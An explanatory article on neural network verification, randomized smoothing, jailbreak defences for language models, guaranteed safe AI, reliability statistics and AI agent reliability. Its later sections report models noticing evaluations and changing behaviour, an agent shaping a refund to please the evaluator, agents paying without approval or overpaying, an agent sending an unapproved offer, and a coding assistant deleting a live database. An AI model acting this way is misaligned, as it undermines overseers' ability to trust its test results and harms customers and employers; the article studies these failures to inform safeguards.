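Neural network verification is the attempt to prove a property such as "changing each pixel by at most ε never alters the label". Testing can't prove this, because an image with 150,528 colour values has 3^150,528 variants even if each value can only stay the same or move one step up or down. A verifier instead calculates limits on what each layer of the network can output.

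Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and a hidden layer of two units. Each unit applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged:

u = ReLU(x + y)  
v = ReLU(x − y)  
score = 3.5 − u − v

A positive score means "stop sign". The original input is (0, 0), which scores 3.5, and ε is 1, so x and y can each be anything from −1 to 1. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest values at each step from those at the step before.

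| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| x − y | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| u | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| v | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| score | −0.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 |

The label never changes, but the interval bounds can't prove it because they allow a score of −0.5. That score would need u and v to both be 2, which is impossible because u is 2 only when y is 1, and v is 2 only when y is −1. The method ignores that both units depend on the same y. Every layer of a deep network loosens the bounds in this way. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods can "make stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

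Branch and bound splits the region and bounds each part separately. If y is between 0 and 1, then x − y is at most 1, so v is at most 1 and the score is at least 3.5 − 2 − 1 = 0.5. If y is between −1 and 0, the same holds with u and v exchanged. Both halves are safe, which completes the proof. When a part remains undecided, the verifier splits it again and also searches for a counterexample, an input that violates the property.

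Better bounds reduce the need for splitting, and the leading tools get them by tracking how each bound depends on the inputs. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 1. So u + v is at most (x + y)/2 + 1 + (x − y)/2 + 1, which is x + 2 because y cancels. Since x is at most 1, u + v is at most 3, and the score is at least 0.5 without any split.

A verifier can also split the problem into cases by whether each ReLU's input is positive. The network is linear within each case, and the four cases here give the exact minimum of 1.5. But n units can have up to 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units, so verifiers depend on good bounds to rule out most cases, many at a time.

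### What verifiers can prove in 2026

An annual competition compares these tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent.

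The 94 per cent is somewhat flattering. Nearly a third of the tasks used networks with only about 4,000 parameters, and the winner settled all of these. On the rest, it settled 91 per cent. The participants also vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track. Results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
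| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers with 100 labels | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a proof is depends on the property being proved as well as the network's size. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. The transformer properties allow every colour value to change by one step, and the benchmark's designers had removed any that a simple method could prove.

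Most of these proofs cover only the region around one image, so each new image needs its own proof. They show that the label stays the same throughout that region, but the label may still be wrong. The two vision transformers label only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Proofs can cover a much larger region when a network has few inputs. One benchmark tests whether 12 small control networks are safe in every state within a given range. The winner proved six safe and found counterexamples for the other six.

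Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier can prove that no allowed change alters the label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images with ten labels, one network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5 per cent and a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent for changes of up to 2/255. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2 per cent and a certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent.

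The verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a tool that reports "proved" usually supplies no evidence. One tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties. That claim needs more support, because the benchmark contains almost no known false properties that could expose a faulty verifier, and ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks mathematical proofs.

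Rounding leaves another gap, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the network runs with rounded ones. A score very close to zero can therefore have a different sign in practice. The 2026 rules deal with this by running every proposed counterexample on one fixed version of the software, which makes the verdicts repeatable, but a borderline case could still get a different verdict on other hardware.

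### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid analysing the network's layers at all. They make many copies of an image, add random noise to each, classify them all and return the most common label. The noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has a probability p above one half under this noise, no change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

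can alter which label is the most probable. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so σ = 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.58.

The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. With a radius of 0.58, an attacker can change one value by 148 of its 255 steps, 1,000 values by almost five steps each, or all 150,528 values by less than half a step each. So this certificate doesn't cover the attack in the weighted-sum example.

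The proof considers the worst possible classifier with p = 0.99. Changing the image by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case, the move is straight towards a flat boundary 2.33σ from the original image, and the classifier mislabels every noisy copy beyond that boundary. After the move, the original label has probability Φ(2.33 − d/σ), which stays above one half until d reaches 2.33σ. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the theorem needs no assumptions about the network.

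The theorem is exact, but p has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower limit for p, which left at most a 0.1 per cent chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit is 0.99993, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius can't exceed about 0.95. As in Freivalds' test, the system generates the randomness itself, so an attacker can't bias the sample.

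Certifying one large image took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. A plain prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by pushing p close to one half, which leaves the most probable label unchanged but often makes the system abstain.

Certified accuracy has improved much since 2019. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification, and train the classifier on cases where the noise removal fails badly. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels.

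| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The newer figures come from only 100 images, so each could be off by about nine percentage points. An error of that size is too small to explain the improvement, but the method still fails to certify most images at a radius of 3.

### Guarantees for language models

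*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text, since a word can't be raised by 0.01 as a colour value can. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training), changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formula for its success rate. If each altered copy has an 80 per cent chance of defeating the attack, a majority vote of 11 copies defeats it 98.8 per cent of the time.

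The 80 per cent figure depends on the assumption that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks falls gradually as more characters change. The paper instead assumes that an attack fails with at least some stated probability, which it estimates from two known kinds of attack. This is more realistic, but a new jailbreak that still works after more changes can violate this assumption too. The theorem for images is much stronger because it limits only the size of the change, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

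Proofs that work through a model's layers exist only for small models. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied ten transformers, the type of network behind language models. These ten, including the compact model TinyBERT, only label the sentiment of a text. The researchers tried to prove that the label stays the same when the vectors (lists of numbers) representing certain words change by at most ε. Such a proof covers any synonym whose vector is that close to the original word's. The paper says that transformer verification is still "at a very early stage".

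Transformers are harder to bound because they multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. If q and k are each between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and also at most k. For q = 0.2 and k = 0.9, the product is 0.18, so q is a much tighter limit than k. When k is smaller than q, k is the tighter limit, but the earlier method always used the same one. Liu and colleagues use the smaller of the two, which they write as q − ReLU(q − k) so that existing techniques for ReLUs apply.

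The competition's largest benchmark also involves language, but the network being checked has only about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model turns each sentence into numbers, and the property to prove is that the small network gives the right label at every point in a box containing many rewordings of the sentence. The winner proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a proof doesn't cover rewordings outside the box.

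*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for bounding the probability that a large language model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. The possible responses form a tree that branches at each token, and the model gives the exact probability of every branch. The method searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. If it finds two, with probabilities of 10^-6 and 3 × 10^-7, the total risk is at least 1.3 × 10^-6, however much of the tree remains unexplored.

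This lower limit can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. An upper limit still depends on sampling. Both limits apply only to the exact prompt tested and rely on a classifier or a person to decide which responses are harmful. No guarantee described here shows that a large chatbot answers safely for every rewording of a question. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) suggests another approach, which relates particular kinds of transformer to simple abstract machines that mathematicians know how to analyse.

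### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system does to the world, as well as about its outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors, proposes giving such a system a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

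Suppose an AI system operates the gates of a dam. The specification is that the water never rises above ten metres, and the world model assumes that the river never brings more than 500 cubic metres per second. The verifier must show that the gates open early enough for every pattern of inflow up to that limit. If a storm brings 600, the proof no longer applies. The proposal therefore recommends cautious world models that allow for more than engineers expect, where feasible. But if the model allows for 2,000, there may be no way to operate the gates that meets the specification.

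Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for less predictable work. Engineers can estimate a river's maximum flow from records, but a system that advises patients or runs a company affects people, and no model covers everything they might do. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or control can still lead to unsafe decisions. The specification can also miss what people intended, as it can for an ordinary program.

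The difficulty of writing proofs is a weaker objection than it was in 2024, because AI has since written formal proofs with millions of lines. If the AI produces a plan or a short control program with a proof attached, the verifier doesn't have to analyse a huge neural network. World models have advanced less. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), which is mainly a research agenda, argues that agents should learn models that a verifier can analyse, and cites work in which researchers could measure a learned model's error.

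The 2026 competition included a small version of this idea. One small network steers a drone that moves in two dimensions, and another, trained to imitate the drone's motion, serves as the world model. The combined network has 275 parameters. The specification is that the drone always returns towards a stable state. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 tasks, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The proofs are about the world model, so they apply to a real drone only as far as its motion matches the model's.

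## How can a very low failure rate be shown, and what do engineers do when it cannot?

Engineers can also fly the real drone and count its failures. This estimates a high failure rate quickly, but showing that a rate is very low takes an enormous number of trials.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and is about 5 per cent when pn = 3. If p were higher than 3/n, the chance of a perfect record over n trials would be less than 5 per cent. Statisticians call the resulting limit the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, p is at most about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. A model that answers 1,000 questions without a mistake could still have an error rate of 0.3 per cent. One mistake in the 1,000 raises the limit to 0.47 per cent.

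The usual target for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. The target isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even if a system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

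### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered an even stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

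Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate can still take decades of testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to published data on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over six versions. If that trend continued, the program would reach one failure per billion hours after 17 bug fixes, assuming it handled one input a minute. But finding the last of those bugs would take about 22 billion test inputs, or 42 years at 1,000 times the normal speed. The other programs would take between 19 and 66 years.

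Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that almost twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run without failures.

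Voting among separately written programs could avoid this problem if the programs fail independently. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million runs, and the system runs them once a second. The vote would then fail about 3 × (10^-6)² × 3,600 ≈ 10^-8 times per hour. Testers could show a failure rate of one in a million for each program with three million runs, which would take only about five weeks.

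The calculation depends on the assumption that the programs fail independently, which the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did not. Butler and Finelli calculate that without this assumption, the vote could fail anywhere from never to about once in 100 hours. Testing the assumption takes as long as testing the whole system, because the vote fails whenever two programs fail together. To show that the vote fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to show that pairs of programs fail together less often than that, which again takes billions of hours.

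Both papers conclude that testing cannot demonstrate such low failure rates for complex software. Littlewood and Strigini also considered combining test results with other evidence, such as a developer's record of good practice, and found that this helps but not nearly enough. A program may still be that reliable, but its users have no way to know.

### What software standards ask for instead

Regulators have had to certify such software anyway. *Design for validation* quotes a British Civil Aviation Authority official who admitted that the authority could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software. The rule of one failure per billion hours, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, excluded software faults. They argued that software should not be exempt from numerical targets that apply to everything else.

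Standards therefore cover how to develop software more than how often it may fail. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, which gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its strictest safety level, but states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

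DO-178C requires developers of the most critical software to show that their tests exercise each condition in the code. For example, a program might apply a van's brakes if the van is moving faster than 10 metres per second and the driver isn't already braking. Three tests are enough to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

This kind of requirement is much less useful for a neural network. Its code consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and processing a single image can run nearly every line. Tests can therefore cover nearly all the code but very little of what the network has learned, which is stored in the weights.

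### Why learned models are harder to test

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are like the cases the system will handle in use. Suppose a model answers 3,000 test questions without a mistake, so the rule gives an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on its error rate. If 1 per cent of users' questions are of a kind that the test left out, and the model gets half of those wrong, its error rate in use is at least 0.5 per cent.

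Ordinary software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini note that one operating system's reliability differed greatly between sites. But language models can also be sensitive to wording. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents. They found that most coped well with simulated technical faults, such as failed tool requests, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions.

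Updates also make a low failure rate harder to show. A programmer who changes one function can often work out which other parts of the program it affects, but retraining a model changes weights that it uses for all its answers, so correcting one mistake can cause another on an unrelated question. Strictly, the count of trials without a failure starts again from zero after each update. Even if the model stays the same, a company may move its database or change the format of its records, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests over time.

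Models can also recognise that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for cases where a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In 96 per cent of the runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

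Anthropic's audit looked for cases where a model's awareness that it might be under evaluation also influenced something it did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the audit as finding this in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

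*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a set of simulated banking tasks, gives a harmless example. An agent running on a Google model had to refund a customer $204. It considered making one payment but reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions", so it paid $121 and $83, which added up to the right amount. But if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, a perfect test record is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help. AISI has therefore built a tool that makes its tests look more like real use.

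### Average success and consistency

An agent that does the same job every day has to get it right every time. If it has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task and its runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on a given task is 0.9^8, or 43 per cent. If it instead always fails on the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest, its chance of eight successes in a row on a randomly chosen task is 90 per cent. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so researchers have started to measure consistency separately.

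Rupawalla ran each of 25 banking tasks eight times. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) took 507 tasks from areas such as hotel bookings and insurance claims and ran each one 20 times. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) gave agents a day's work in a simulated organisation, with other models playing their coworkers, and ran each of 100 tasks three times. The last column shows how often all of a task's runs would succeed if the tasks were equally hard and the runs were independent.

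| Model | Runs per task | Average success | Tasks with success in every run | If tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, banking | 8 | 55% | 32% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, banking | 8 | 42% | 24% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, banking | 8 | 38.5% | 0% | 0.05% |
| Claude Opus 5, business services | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3, business services | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.0015% |
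| GPT-6.2 Astra, office work | 3 | 68.2% | 50.0% | 32% |

Most of these agents were far more consistent than the last column predicts, because they nearly always succeed on some tasks and nearly always fail on others. The same pattern limits voting and retrying. It also means an agent's owner can gain a lot by finding out which tasks the agent does well and giving it only those.

Models with similar average success rates can differ greatly in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon had similar averages on the 25 banking tasks, but Claude succeeded on every attempt for six tasks and Gemini did so for none. Gemini completed 19 tasks at least once, two more than Claude, so a test that counted the best of eight attempts would have ranked Gemini higher.

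Even a perfect record in these tests is weak evidence that an agent is reliable on a single task. An agent with a 69 per cent success rate on a task has a 5 per cent chance of passing all eight runs. With 20 runs, an agent with an 86 per cent success rate has the same chance of passing them all.

Consistency seems to be improving more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues evaluated models released over about two years and found that overall reliability improved only slightly. They measure consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Smaller models often did as well as larger ones, perhaps partly because consistent failure also scores well.

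Making a model deterministic does not always make it more reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. One agent completed about 78 per cent of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only 36 per cent in all ten. The researchers also removed the randomness from three smaller models, using temperature zero and batch-invariant kernels. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose by about five percentage points for two of the models and fell by about six for the third.

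Clearer instructions helped more, raising the share of tasks completed in all three runs from 45 to 58 per cent for GPT-5 and from 61 to 67 per cent for Claude. But the researchers wrote these instructions with the help of the grading program, so the agents had more precise information about what the test would reward. Real users often don't know in advance which details will matter.

### Handing control to something simpler

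None of these success rates is anywhere near one failure in a billion hours. Engineers can instead design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on the model's failure rate. *Design for validation* states the principle that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately.

The Simplex architecture applies this to control systems. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A much simpler monitor checks each command and switches control to a safe fallback before the machine reaches a state from which the fallback could not recover. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the fallback.

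Suppose a delivery van has a learned controller that requests an acceleration ten times a second, and the van must not exceed 10 metres per second. If the van is travelling at 9.9 and the controller requests 2 metres per second squared, it would reach 10.1 a tenth of a second later. A speed limiter cuts the request to 1, which brings the speed to exactly 10. If the van starts within the limit and every step keeps it there, it never exceeds the limit, whatever the controller requests.

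A second monitor can stop the van before it hits something. If the brakes slow the van by 4 metres per second squared, stopping from its full speed of 10 metres per second takes 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres. The van can travel another metre before the next check, so at full speed the monitor lets the controller drive only if the nearest obstacle is at least 13.5 metres away. If the obstacle is closer, the monitor applies the brakes until the van stops. A van that passes one check will still have the 12.5 metres it needs to stop if it fails the next.

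| Property | Guaranteed? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The van stays below 10 metres per second | Yes | An accurate speed sensor and a motor that obeys the limiter |
| It stops before a stationary obstacle that the sensor detects in time | Yes | An accurate distance sensor and brakes that work as assumed |
| It avoids a person who steps out five metres ahead | No | – |
| It delivers the parcel to the right address | No | – |
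| It delivers the parcel at all | No | – |

The last row follows because a van that never moves satisfies both guarantees. The guarantees also fail if their assumptions are false. On ice, the brakes might slow the van by only 1 metre per second squared, so stopping would take 50 metres. If the distance sensor is itself a neural network that looks for obstacles in camera images, the van can hit anything the network misses.

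The monitor still makes testing much more practical. Suppose the controller causes a dangerous situation at most once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and brakes fail at most once in a million of those situations. The van then has at most one accident of this kind per billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting those two figures takes about 3,000 hours of driving without a dangerous situation and three million tests of the monitor and brakes without a failure. Machines could run most of the three million tests, but the tests would have to resemble the situations that the controller really causes. If most of those situations occur on ice, tests on dry roads provide little evidence of how often the monitor and brakes would fail.

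A van's fallback can be to stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback must be a simpler controller that can fly it. A software agent can usually stop or ask a person for help.

### Limiting what an agent can do

A program that checks an agent's requests can do the same job as the speed limiter. In some of Rupawalla's tasks, an agent needed an employee's approval before it paid anyone. Three of the four models broke this rule, in 41 of the 188 attempts in which they paid. In 31 they paid without approval, and in the other ten they paid more or less than the approved amount. One agent transferred $51,800 when the bank had authorised only $43,650, although it had read that its request for a higher amount was still pending. The fourth model, Grok 4.7, never broke the rule in 67 attempts, but by the rule of three its true failure rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent.

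A payment system that compared every transfer with the approved amount would have blocked all 41. This check takes a few lines of ordinary code, so enforcing this rule no longer depends on the model.

It would not have caught another common mistake. When a customer returned some goods, all four models at least sometimes subtracted the processing fees from the refund and then charged them again. In 23 attempts this cost the customer $344.20. Each step seemed reasonable by itself, and no limit on a single transaction would reveal the problem. A check on the total the customer received would reveal it, but someone would have to think of adding that check beforehand.

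*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports include how many prohibited actions an agent attempted and how many the controls blocked. It also recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before testing, so that nobody can lower the standard after seeing the scores.

Limiting what a system can do works better than instructing it not to do something. Rabanser and colleagues mention an incident in which Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Without delete access to the database, the assistant could not have done this, however it interpreted its instructions.

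### Actions that can be undone

If an agent needs write access to a database, regular backups can make its mistakes much less harmful. Making actions reversible gives people time to find and correct mistakes, though it doesn't make them rarer.

Many office actions can't be undone. In one of Barres and colleagues' tasks, an agent worked for a television station that had to move an advertiser's programme. The agent needed the sales manager's written approval before offering the advertiser a new slot. GPT-6.2 Astra followed this rule in one run but made an offer without approval in the other two. In one of those, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it. Holding outgoing emails for an hour would have helped only if somebody had noticed the mistake and cancelled the email in that time.

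More computation may not solve this. When Barres and colleagues let models reason for longer, failures to take a required action fell by 30 per cent, but actions the models should not have taken fell by only 10 per cent.

### Human review

The usual safeguard for actions that nobody can undo or check automatically is to have a person approve them first. Rabanser and colleagues argue that such review is why AI coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time can be useful to someone who reviews its work, but it would be unacceptable if it worked alone.

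A reviewer has a false acceptance rate, like any other checker, and an employer can measure it by adding known mistakes to the agent's outputs. The rule of three applies here too, so a reviewer who catches all 30 planted mistakes might still miss up to 10 per cent of such mistakes in the long run. The planted mistakes have to be as hard to spot as the agent's own.

People can find the work itself difficult. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the same simulated workdays as the agents. The average agent outperformed the professionals on everything except discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence, where it did no better. Agents passed only 61 per cent of the discretion and fairness checks, so a reviewer with similar judgment would probably approve some of the same mistakes.

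Replacing the reviewer with a model is cheaper but can be much worse. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade the agents' work without a list of what to check, four missed more than half the failed runs. In the television example, a reviewer who doesn't know that the sales manager must agree first would see only a polite and helpful email.
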